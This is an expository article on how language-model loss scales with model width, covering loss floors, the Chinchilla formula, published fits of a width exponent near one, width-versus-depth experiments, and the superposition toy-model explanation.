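# How language-model loss falls with model width, and what the exponent says about capability

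## Loss, width and power laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a trained neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. For language models the error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls regularly enough as models grow that researchers fit curves to small models and use them to choose the size of large ones. In most of these curves, size means the number of trained weights. Some recent work instead uses width, the length of the vectors that carry information about each token through the model. In that work, the part of the loss that a better model could remove shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to width.

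### Loss and its floor

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11 nats. The average is 1.03 nats per token, the same as if each token had received a probability of about 0.36. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave all of them equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

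No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is uncertain. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A predictor with exactly these proportions has an average loss of 0.61 nats, and nothing can do better on this phrase. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69. The gap of 0.08 is the model's own fault. In general, if p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's, then

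−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The left side is the expected loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, and q does not appear in it, so no change to the model can affect it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from text to model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaged over contexts, the first term is the irreducible loss, or floor, and the second is the reducible loss. The identity is exact. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) puts the same point in terms of an omniscient predictor, whose loss is still the entropy.

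The floor depends on the corpus, tokenizer and context length, so there is no single floor for English. More context never raises the average uncertainty about the next token, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, so a model with a longer context window has the same floor or a lower one. Splitting the same text into different tokens also changes the loss per token. Nobody can compute the floor directly for real text, since almost any passage of fifty words occurs only once and p is unobservable. Researchers instead estimate it by extrapolating the loss curve to the level it seems to be approaching.

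A model can memorise its training text, so the loss that matters is on text it has not trained on. Researchers usually hold some text back to measure this. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 0.66 billion of their 22.9 billion tokens as a test set. If training passes over each piece of text only once, the training loss is nearly as good a measure, because the model predicts each batch before that batch affects the weights. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted their curves to smoothed training loss. Their data did repeat a little. Their longest run, of 1.4 trillion tokens, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the main web collection 1.24 times. At 500 billion tokens, about the length of the longest runs behind their curves, the same proportions give 1.2 and 0.44 passes, so only Wikipedia repeated, and it was 1% of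 the mixture.

### Width, depth and parameter count

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of m numbers, where m is the width. The vector then passes through ℓ layers, where ℓ is the depth. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so its length stays m through every layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the language-model head converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

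Width and depth plausibly help in different ways. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes width as representational capacity within each layer and depth as additional processing steps. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and any number of more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, set by the model's width.

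The parameter count N follows from the sizes of the matrices. In the standard design an attention block has four matrices of m × m weights: three produce the queries, keys and values that determine which positions exchange information, and the fourth projects the result back into the vector. That makes 4m². The feed-forward block expands the vector to 4m numbers and compresses it again, which takes two matrices of 4m² weights each, or 8m². A layer therefore has 12m² weights, and the whole model has

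N ≈ 12m²ℓ

if one leaves out small terms and the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors. A model with m = 4,096 and ℓ = 32 has about 201 million weights per layer and 6.4 billion in all. With a vocabulary of 50,257 its embedding matrix would add 206 million, about as much as one more layer. In very small models the embeddings are a much larger share, and it then matters a good deal whether a researcher counts them.

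Doubling the width at constant depth multiplies N by four. In practice, model builders usually increase width and depth together. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues describe a model with 73 million parameters, a width of 640 and 10 layers, and another with 6.8 billion parameters, a width of 3,584 and 40 layers. A plot of loss against width for such a family also includes the effect of depth, which is the main difficulty in attributing anything to width alone.

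For some years researchers paid little attention to this, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly mattered once N was fixed. A transformer with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But a 3% difference in total loss is a larger share of the reducible loss, about 9% if the total were 2.5 nats and the floor 1.7. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) disputes the older finding and gives depth and width different exponents.

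### Power laws

A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = C/x^α, where C is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives

ln y = ln C − α ln x

which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent fixes what each multiplication of x buys. Doubling x leaves a fraction 2^−α of y, wherever on the line one starts. At an exponent of 1 that is 50%, and at 0.34 it is 79%. A tenfold increase leaves 10% in the first case and 46% in the second. The constant C sets the height of the line and has no effect on these fractions.

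When the loss has a floor, the total loss no longer gives a straight line on log-log axes. Suppose a hypothetical model family has a floor of 1.7 nats, a reducible loss of 0.4 nats at a width of 1,024, and an exponent of 1. Each doubling of width halves the reducible loss, to 0.2 at 2,048 and 0.1 at 4,096, while the total goes from 2.1 to 1.9 to 1.8. The total falls by about 10% and then 5%, which looks as if improvement is slowing to a stop. Fitting a pure power law to the total gives a small exponent that depends on the range of widths, and subtracting the wrong floor gives the wrong exponent for the reducible loss.

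The exponent also describes how quickly loss falls but doesn't explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

### From learning curves to the Chinchilla formula

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. They found power laws in all four domains, but the exponents were much smaller than theory predicted, at only 0.06 to 0.09 for language models.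 Better architectures lowered the error without increasing the exponent. For instance, two different recurrent networks had almost exactly the same exponent of 0.066 on word prediction. The group also sketched the curve that most later work assumes, in which error stays close to that of guessing when data are scarce, then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at the irreducible error, though they never reached this last stage on real applications.

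Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, turned to transformers and varied the parameter count N as well as the amount of data. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Given enough data, loss fell as a power law in N with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling N multiplied the loss by 0.95. They fitted the power law to the whole loss, with no floor in the formula. They knew the curve would have to flatten eventually, because the entropy of language is above zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

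Hestness and colleagues had already used a constant term for translation models of a fixed size, where it stood for the error that remains once the model runs out of capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss on images, video and mathematics problems, and interpreted the constant as a property of the data. They called the constant the irreducible loss and identified it with the entropy of the data; the rest was the reducible loss, which they identified with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data distribution and the model. This assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, size and computation would match the true distribution exactly. If it would not, the fitted constant includes the transformer's remaining error and overstates the entropy. The constant was well determined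 for small images, but the group reported that even the largest models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate for language.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, did put a number on it. They trained more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor. A/N^α is the loss that remains because a model of finite size cannot represent the true distribution even after perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The group used it to ask how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens, and their answer favoured far more data than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. They then trained a model on that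 principle and named it Chinchilla. Its computation was about that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

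Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss slightly relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by more. Measured results matched the predicted order, with Chinchilla predicting text better than Gopher on all 19 subsets of the Pile, a public text collection, on which they were compared. The loss floor, E, makes up most of the predicted loss for both models, so a modest error in E would change the reducible part a great deal.

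These constants come from one corpus and one fitting procedure. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits them on a different web corpus, C4, with α and β forced to be equal, and gets a floor of about 1.87 and 0.35 for both exponents. The additive form is also a choice. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) keeps the floor but combines the size and data terms as Kaplan and colleagues did, without claiming that this is the only workable form. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute widens.

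The formula also has no separate term for width, because N combines width with depth. Liu and colleagues replaced A/N^α with C/m^α_m, where m is the width and α_m is the width exponent, and found an exponent close to one. Part of the difference from 0.34 comes from the change of variable, since N grows faster than the square of the width in most model families, which makes the same curve steeper when plotted against m. This raises the questions of how loss depends on width, when depth and data usually change along with it, and what a given fall in loss implies about ability. On the second question, Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss may still differ in how well they reason.

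## What measurements of loss against width show

### Shape at a fixed parameter count

The 2020 shape experiment by Kaplan and colleagues gave researchers little reason to study width. Of the two models compared above, the 6-layer one had a width about 715 times its depth, and the 48-layer one had a width about 33 times its depth. By the 12m²ℓ rule, they had 1.32 and 1.47 billion parameters respectively.

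This was a controlled experiment, since the team chose the shapes and kept the parameter count constant, but it measured an exchange of width for depth. At a fixed parameter count, doubling the width means cutting the depth to a quarter. A flat loss shows only that the gain from added width roughly offset the damage from lost depth, and each could still have a large effect. Measuring the effect of width alone requires holding depth fixed, or estimating the effect of depth and subtracting it. The best-known estimate of the width exponent does neither, because it compares models whose depth grows with their width.

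### Comparing published models

Liu and colleagues made that estimate in 2025. They trained no language models for it and instead took four families that developers had already released: OPT from Meta (125 million to 66 billion parameters), the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba (0.5 to 72 billion), and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI (70 million to 12 billion). They measured the loss of each model on Wikipedia articles, a sample of the Pile, the web corpus C4, and a collection of books called BookCorpus. From each collection they drew 10,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. They then fitted all the losses at once with

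L = C_m/m^α_m + K

where K takes a separate value for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. That makes 16 constants. C_m and α_m are common to all the models and texts, so the fit has 18 free parameters.

The fit gave α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the width term to 53% of its value, compared with 50% for an exponent of exactly 1. Within a family and on one text collection, loss plotted against 1/m was close to a straight line, and the lines had similar slopes, so the group used one C_m for all families. Loss did not approach zero as the width grew, so K has to include the loss that remains, along with anything else that does not depend on width.

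The group also calculated a width exponent for the Chinchilla models. Parameter count in that family grows as the 2.52 power of width, and a later re-analysis of the Chinchilla runs put the parameter exponent at 0.35. Multiplying the two gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. So two different sets of models agree on how quickly loss falls with width when developers enlarge models in the usual way, although much besides width changes when they do.

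Wider models in these families are generally deeper too. Pythia's smallest model has 6 layers and its largest has 36. A few pairs of models have the same width but different depths: Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are 2,048 wide, with 16 and 24 layers, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models are 5,120 wide, with 48 and 64 layers. A formula that uses only width must predict the same loss for both models in a pair. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem. In their discussion, they rewrote C_m/m^α_m as the sum of a function of width and a function of depth, which is possible only because depth follows width in these families. Their 0.91 is therefore an exponent for width and depth increasing together.

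The range of widths is also fairly small. In the published configurations, widths run from 512 (Pythia-70M) to 9,216 (OPT-66B), a factor of 18, and GPT-2 covers only a factor of 2.1. Suppose the width term were 1 nat at a width of 512. At 9,216 it would be 0.056 nats with an exponent of 1, and 0.074 with an exponent of 0.9. The two curves are never more than 0.04 nats apart in between, and adjusting C_m and K brings them closer still. If the group used every released size in the ranges they give, they had 108 losses from 27 models, but those losses are not all independent measurements, because a model that trained badly will tend to do badly on all four collections.

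Each family has its own tokenizer, and the group measured loss per token. If one tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% more tokens than another, two equally good predictors will have losses per token that differ by about 9%. This difference in units multiplies every part of the loss, including the width term, so K cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Families with different tokenizers should therefore have somewhat different values of C_m, and forcing them to share one may shift the exponent. More generally, Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are the same across language models while the coefficients depend on data and architecture. If they are right, the 2025 fit was wrong to assume a shared C_m, though the similar slopes in the raw data suggest that the error may not be large.

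Training also differs between families. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion. K accounts for this if the extra training lowers the loss by the same amount at every width. It does not account for differences within a family, such as the lower learning rate that developers usually give larger models. Liu and Gore relate the loss that remains from incomplete training to the learning rate summed over the whole run. On that account, the wider models in a family have more of this loss left, which would make the fitted exponent too small. Memorisation could make Pythia's exponent too large, because EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, so the Pile sample may include text from its training data, and larger models memorise more.

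Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group, discuss the 0.91 exponent in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They regard its match with the superposition theory only as a reason to test whether the theory predicts how loss changes when someone alters the width. The fit did not involve such an intervention.

### Separating width from depth

All three members of the 2025 group took part in a second study that dealt with depth directly. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, judged that most open model families cover too little range in width and depth to separate the two, and that pooling families mixes in differences of architecture and training. They used the Chinchilla runs instead. These came from one developer and included many combinations of model size and training length. Other researchers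 had already reconstructed the parameter count, token count and loss of each run, and Hoffmann and colleagues had published a table of widths and depths. The new study fitted

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

which has seven free parameters: three coefficients, three exponents and the floor L₀. The form assumes that width and depth contribute separately. The group expects terms involving both to matter less as models grow, and says that they may be important in small ones.

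The fit used 203 runs and gave a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. The table shows this fit beside two checks. In the first, the group excluded the first and last layers from the depth, because those layers behaved differently from the rest in the models they examined. In the second, they used the bootstrap, refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the same runs.

| Exponent | Main fit | Fit with depth counted as ℓ − 2 | Bootstrap mean and standard deviation |
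|---|---|---|---|
| Width, α_m | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Depth, α_ℓ | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.01 ± 0.02 |
| Tokens, α_D | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |

The new width exponent is a little higher than the earlier 0.88, although both come from the Chinchilla runs. Some increase is expected when depth has its own term. Depth in these models grows roughly as the 0.67 power of width, so if the depth term is inversely proportional to depth, it falls as the 0.67 power of width, more slowly than the width term. Liu and Gore calculate that in a model of the best shape the width term is twice the depth term. If the width exponent is 1, the slope of the two terms combined is then about ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.67 = 0.89. A true width exponent of 1 is therefore compatible with the lower figures that come from treating width and depth together, but those figures can't count as separate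 confirmation of it.

On average, the formula's predictions differed from the measured loss by 0.4%, or 0.01 nats on a loss of 2.5. The fit is close, but the floor and the data term make up most of the loss, so a formula can predict the total accurately even if it divides the remainder wrongly between width and depth.

It is hard to separate the effects of width and depth on loss because the two are so closely correlated. Doubling the width of a Chinchilla model typically comes with about 1.6 times the depth. If every model followed this relationship exactly, a depth term with an exponent of 1.2 would be identical to a second width term with an exponent of 0.8, and no fit could distinguish them, however much data it used. The fit can separate them only because the models deviate from the relationship. Liu and Gore encountered the extreme case in the Farseer family, where width is exactly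 proportional to depth, so they could not identify the two coefficients and could only fit a single term for parameter count.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues excluded the 40 runs with the highest losses, 16% of the total. Most of these were at an early stage of training and did not lie on the same curves as the rest. The group chose the number by trying many. As they excluded more runs, the standard errors fell to a minimum and then rose as usable data disappeared. They stopped at 40, where the error on the depth exponent had begun to rise. Excluding more runs made little difference to the exponents. Because of the exclusions, the formula describes well-trained models rather than all models. Selecting runs by their loss, the quantity under study, is also riskier than setting a minimum for training tokens in advance, and choosing the cutoff by the standard error tends to make the stated error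 too small.

The group also tested the formula on held-out runs. They split the 203 runs at random, fitted the formula to 80%, predicted the remaining 20%, and repeated this ten times. The average error was 0.41% on the fitted runs and 0.40% on the others, so seven parameters are not too many for the data. However, a random split leaves models of the same sizes and shapes on both sides, so it tests only interpolation. Holding out the widest models, or those furthest from the usual relation between width and depth, would test whether the separate terms are meaningful.

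The bootstrap result for depth is odd. Its spread is 0.02, a fifteenth of the stated error of 0.3. The stated error comes from how slowly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and a larger depth exponent combined with a larger depth coefficient fits almost as well. The mean of the resampled fits is normally close to the original fit, but here it is 1.01, more than nine spreads below the main estimate of 1.2. The group does not explain the gap. The fitting program may have stopped too early. It improves its parameters in small steps, and if it began every resample with the exponents near 1 and stopped before moving them far, the answers would cluster near 1 whatever the data. This is a conjecture, but until someone tests it, the larger error is safer to use. At twice that error, the depth exponent could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8.

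Another weakness of the resampling is that it drew individual runs. Many runs share a model shape and differ only in training length, so a resample nearly always contains much the same shapes as the original. Resampling whole shapes, each with all its runs, would better show how much the width and depth exponents depend on a few models.

The same group's estimates have at least been stable for width. Liu and colleagues presented an earlier version of the split formula in slides for the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, with exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. The later position paper by Liu and Gore also shows good fits to Chinchilla and Pythia, but with the exponents set in advance to 1 for width, 1 for depth and one third for training. These fits show that the theoretical values are compatible with the data, but they are not new estimates. Liu and Gore also concede that Pythia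 covers too small a range of sizes to be conclusive about width and depth.

In the same paper's split formula, with coefficients fitted to Chinchilla, the best width is about 64 times the depth. Liu and Gore estimate that ratios from 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%, and suggest that Kaplan and colleagues may have been looking at this flat region. This fits the 48-layer model, which had a ratio of 33, but the 6-layer model had a ratio of 715. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the size-related loss is proportional to 128/m + 1/ℓ, which is 0.10 for the deep model and 0.20 for the shallow one. The Chinchilla formula puts the size-related loss at about 0.3 nats for models with 1.4 billion parameters, so doubling it would add more than 10% to a total loss of 2.5 nats. Kaplan and colleagues found a difference of 3%. Either the coefficients don't carry over to their models, or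 having few layers raises the loss less than an inverse-depth law implies. The second explanation would not be very surprising at a depth of 6, because Liu and Gore claim the formula only for large models.

### Experiments that vary shape or width

None of the exponents near 1 comes from an experiment that varied width while holding depth and training fixed. The four-family fit compares models that different developers built for other purposes. The Chinchilla runs came from a single programme, but they differed in parameter count and training length, and width and depth rose together. Researchers have since run several smaller experiments with more control over shape, but the results don't agree very well.

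The most extensive measurements come from *Gemstones*, a suite of 22 models by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025). They noted that models in earlier scaling studies, and most commercial models, lie close to one line relating width to depth, and set out to cover combinations on either side of it. Their models have 11 widths, from 256 to 3,072, and 18 depths, from 3 to 80 layers, in groups of nearly equal parameter count between 50 million and 2 billion. The largest groups each contain a conventional model, a wide one and a deep one. They trained every model on 350 billion tokens from the same corpus and saved a copy every 2 billion tokens, for more than 4,000 copies in all.

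For a given amount of training compute, the deeper Gemstones models reached lower loss. They also took considerably longer to train on typical parallel hardware, so a developer who is short of time may still prefer a wide model. Shape made a consistent difference here, unlike in Kaplan's result, but the comparison is again between width and depth and doesn't give an exponent for width.

Gemstones also shows how much a fitted exponent can depend on which runs are included. McLeish and colleagues estimated the exponent with which the best parameter count grows as the compute budget increases. With one fitting method, it was 0.46 when they used all the saved copies of the models and 0.80 when they used only those from after 120 billion tokens. With a second method, it changed only from 0.70 to 0.75. They also picked five Gemstones models that resembled five Chinchilla models in size and shape,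 and fitted each set of five separately. With only these models, the exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for Chinchilla and fell from 0.70 to 0.63 for Gemstones. These exponents describe parameter count rather than width, but an estimate of α_m from the Chinchilla runs alone could be about as sensitive to the choice of models.

Other shape experiments support a broad optimum. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) examines models in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward weights. With total and active parameter counts held roughly constant, models whose width was only 10 times their depth generally had higher losses. The lowest losses came at intermediate ratios such as 42, and raising the ratio to 136 did not reliably reduce loss. These results are consistent with the optimum of about 64 inferred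 from Chinchilla, despite the different architecture.

However, the best ratio of width to depth may change as models grow. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small transformers that read text one byte at a time. They tested 152 configurations, varying width and depth within each of twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. The best depth grew as about the 0.46 power of the parameter count. It should grow as the 0.33 power if width and depth both have an exponent of 1, and depth in the Chinchilla models grew as roughly the 0.25 power.

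The higher figure implies a particular ratio between the width and depth exponents. If the parameter count is proportional to m²ℓ and the loss is the sum of a width term and a depth term, then as models grow, the loss is lowest when the two terms shrink in proportion. Depth then grows as the α_m/α_ℓ power of width. If the best depth grows as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, width grows as the 0.27 power, so α_m/α_ℓ is 1.7. With a width exponent of 1, the depth exponent would have to be about 0.6, which is at the very edge of the range that the Chinchilla fit allows. This calculation is not very reliable, because the models are tiny by current standards. Sun and colleagues also kept the parameter count constant by adjusting the feed-forward blocks, and the number of attention heads changed with the width, so they compared whole designs rather than widths and depths alone.

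The closest thing to a direct measurement is a width sweep in *The Depth Delusion*, which keeps the depth at 16 layers:

| Width | Parameters | Loss | Change from the previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38.5 million | 3.929 | |
| 512 | 102 million | 3.435 | −0.494 |
| 1,024 | 305 million | 3.128 | −0.307 |
| 1,536 | 609 million | 3.049 | −0.079 |

With an exponent of 1, each doubling of the width should bring half the improvement of the one before. The second doubling here brought 62% of the improvement of the first. Fitting only the first three models gives an exponent of 0.69, and fitting only the last three gives about 1.4. A curve fitted to all four has an exponent of about 0.8 and a constant of about 2.8 nats, but a curve refitted with the exponent set to 1 still comes within 0.03 nats of every model. So the sweep is compatible with an exponent near 1 but does little to establish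 it. Four models covering a factor of 6 in width can't determine the exponent more precisely, especially when the constant is unknown.

The companion sweep holds width at 512 and varies depth. Loss fell from 3.945 at 2 layers to 3.543 at 8 and 3.435 at 16, then rose to 3.468 at 24. *The Depth Delusion* attributes the rise to a critical depth beyond which extra layers raise the loss. If loss followed an inverse-depth term, it would have fallen by about 0.02 nats between 16 and 24 layers instead of rising by 0.03. The difference is small enough that a poorly tuned learning rate in the deepest model could account for it. But Gemstones found an advantage for deep models at equal compute, and the Chinchilla fit has to subtract the effect of depth to obtain its width exponent.

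## Why the exponent might be near one

With so few direct measurements, much of the case for a width exponent of 1 rests on theory. In the same paper as their four-family fit, Liu and colleagues proposed that a language model represents many more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the text that the model tracks, such as the identity of a token or the presence of a date. Each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional vector, and these directions overlap, which causes errors that shrink as 1/m. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition. If this explanation is right, the exponent comes from geometry and should be about the same for any ordinary text. Most older theories derive the exponent from the statistics of the text, which would make a value near 1 more or less a coincidence.

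### The toy model

Liu and colleagues adapted a small network that Elhage and colleagues had built at Anthropic for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It has no attention blocks and reads no text. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is active with probability p_i. An active feature takes a value between 0 and 2, all equally likely, and an inactive one is 0. The network has to compress this list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

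h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

W is an n × m matrix whose row W_i is the vector for feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, or biases. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over the features and averaged over many inputs.

The network can do better by letting features share dimensions than by giving perpendicular vectors to the m most frequent features and ignoring the others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) describe a simple case in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, where the network gives one of the ignored features a vector pointing in exactly the opposite direction to an existing one. When only one of the two features is active, the other's output receives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. Errors occur only when both are active at once, so superposition adds little error when features are rare. If each feature is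 active with probability 0.005, the added error is about 1/200 of the error saved by representing the extra feature.

The amount of superposition in a network depends on the feature frequencies, so Liu and colleagues used weight decay to vary it while keeping the data the same. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Positive weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, leaving about m features with vectors of length near 1. The group calls this weak superposition. Negative values pulled the length of every vector towards 1, so all n features kept a vector and the vectors had to overlap, which the group calls strong superposition.

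### When rare features are dropped

In the ideal case of weak superposition, the network reproduces the m most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. A dropped feature costs its squared value whenever it is active, and the average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 2 is 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n)

or 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features. Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^−α and α above 1. Replacing the sum by an integral from m to n gives

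L ∝ [m^−(α−1) − n^−(α−1)] / (α − 1)

When n is large enough for the second term to be negligible, the loss falls as m^−(α−1), so the width exponent is α_m = α − 1. With α = 1.2, for example, the exponent is 0.2, and doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13%. A width exponent of 1 would require α = 2.

Other frequency distributions don't give a power law. If the frequencies fall in a straight line to zero, the loss is proportional to (1 − m/n)², and a network with room for a tenth of the features still has 81% of the loss. If they fall exponentially, so does the loss. The case α = 1 matters most for language because word frequencies roughly follow it, and the loss then falls only with the logarithm of the width. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with these frequencies, the tokens outside the 2,048 most common account for about 28% of all occurrences, and those outside the top 4,096 for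 about 22%. Doubling the width would therefore remove less than a quarter of the loss, compared with half for an exponent of 1.

The trained networks' losses were close to the calculated values but slightly higher, because the networks did not always keep exactly the most frequent features. In the nine settings closest to the ideal, the measured exponents were close to α − 1.

### When every feature keeps a vector

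In strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the errors come from overlaps between feature vectors. Suppose only feature j is active, with value v. Every other output i should be zero, but it receives v times W_i·W_j, the overlap between the two vectors. The squared error is proportional to (W_i·W_j)². The loss therefore depends on how small the squared overlaps can be when there are more vectors than dimensions.

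Welch published a lower limit in 1974. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with ν at least m,

max |w_i·w_j| ≥ √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

where the maximum is over all pairs of different vectors. To see why, put the overlaps in a ν × ν table. Each diagonal entry is 1, because each vector has length 1, so the diagonal adds up to ν. This sum is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues, and at most m of these are nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions. The sum of m numbers that add up to ν has its smallest possible sum of squares when they are all equal, and this is ν²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of the entries. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal leaves at least ν²/m − ν for the ν(ν − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

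Three vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane reach the bound, with overlaps of size ½. For 50,257 vectors, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.00096 in 1,024 dimensions, which corresponds to angles of about 88 degrees, and 0.00047 in 2,048 dimensions. When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average for randomly oriented vectors. Training can therefore barely reduce the average, though it can make overlaps more even or give frequent features smaller overlaps.

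These small errors affect a very large number of outputs, and the biases remove most of them. A negative bias turns slight interference into zero, but it also subtracts the same amount from features that really are active. If E features are active at once, the interference at each output has a typical size proportional to √(E/m). To silence nearly all the inactive outputs, the bias has to be larger than this by a factor that grows as √ln(n/E). Each active feature then has a squared error proportional to (E/m) ln(n/E), and the total for all E of them is proportional to

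(E²/m) ln(n/E)

Apart from a constant, this agrees with the formula that Guo and colleagues derive for large E. The formula still varies with width as 1/m and depends on the number of features only through a logarithm.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using three very different frequency distributions:

| Feature frequencies | Loss under weak superposition | Width exponent under strong superposition |
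|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−i/400) | Not a power law | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Power law, i^−1.2 | Power law at larger widths | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linear, n − i | Not a power law | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

The exponent for the linear distribution is about two standard errors below 1. For the power-law and linear distributions, the group also left out the two narrowest networks, which did not fall on the line. Still, the exponents are much closer to each other than the weak-superposition formula predicts. Changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not the exponent.

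The exponent did rise when the frequencies were very unequal. The Welch bound holds with equality only if all overlaps are the same size, and real vectors can achieve this only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 of them. In the trained networks, the number of vectors longer than 1 was roughly m²/2, or n if that was smaller, and their average squared overlap was close to the Welch limit. The remaining, rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In the worst case these overlaps don't shrink as the network widens, and the rare features contribute a loss proportional to their total frequency. With p_i proportional to i^−α, the frequency beyond rank m²/2 is proportional to m^−2(α−1). The measured exponents were close to

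α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

so the exponent is about 1 until α reaches 1.5, and about 2 when α is 2.

This rule is less secure than the 1/m result, and Liu and colleagues present it as an observation they can only partly explain. If the loss were simply the sum of a 1/m term and an m^−2(α−1) term, the slower-falling term would dominate at large widths, and the exponent would be the smaller of 1 and 2(α−1), not the larger. They suggest that training arranges the vectors so that the faster-falling term makes up most of the loss. The range of widths they tested may also have contributed to the result. The experiments behind the rule used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and above a width of about 45 every feature can have a well-separated vector, so the slower term should disappear. When they repeated the experiments with widths from 50 to 150, the exponent was still near 1 for α below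 1.5, but for larger α it rose less than the rule predicts. A network with far more than m²/2 features at every width would be a stricter test of the rule.

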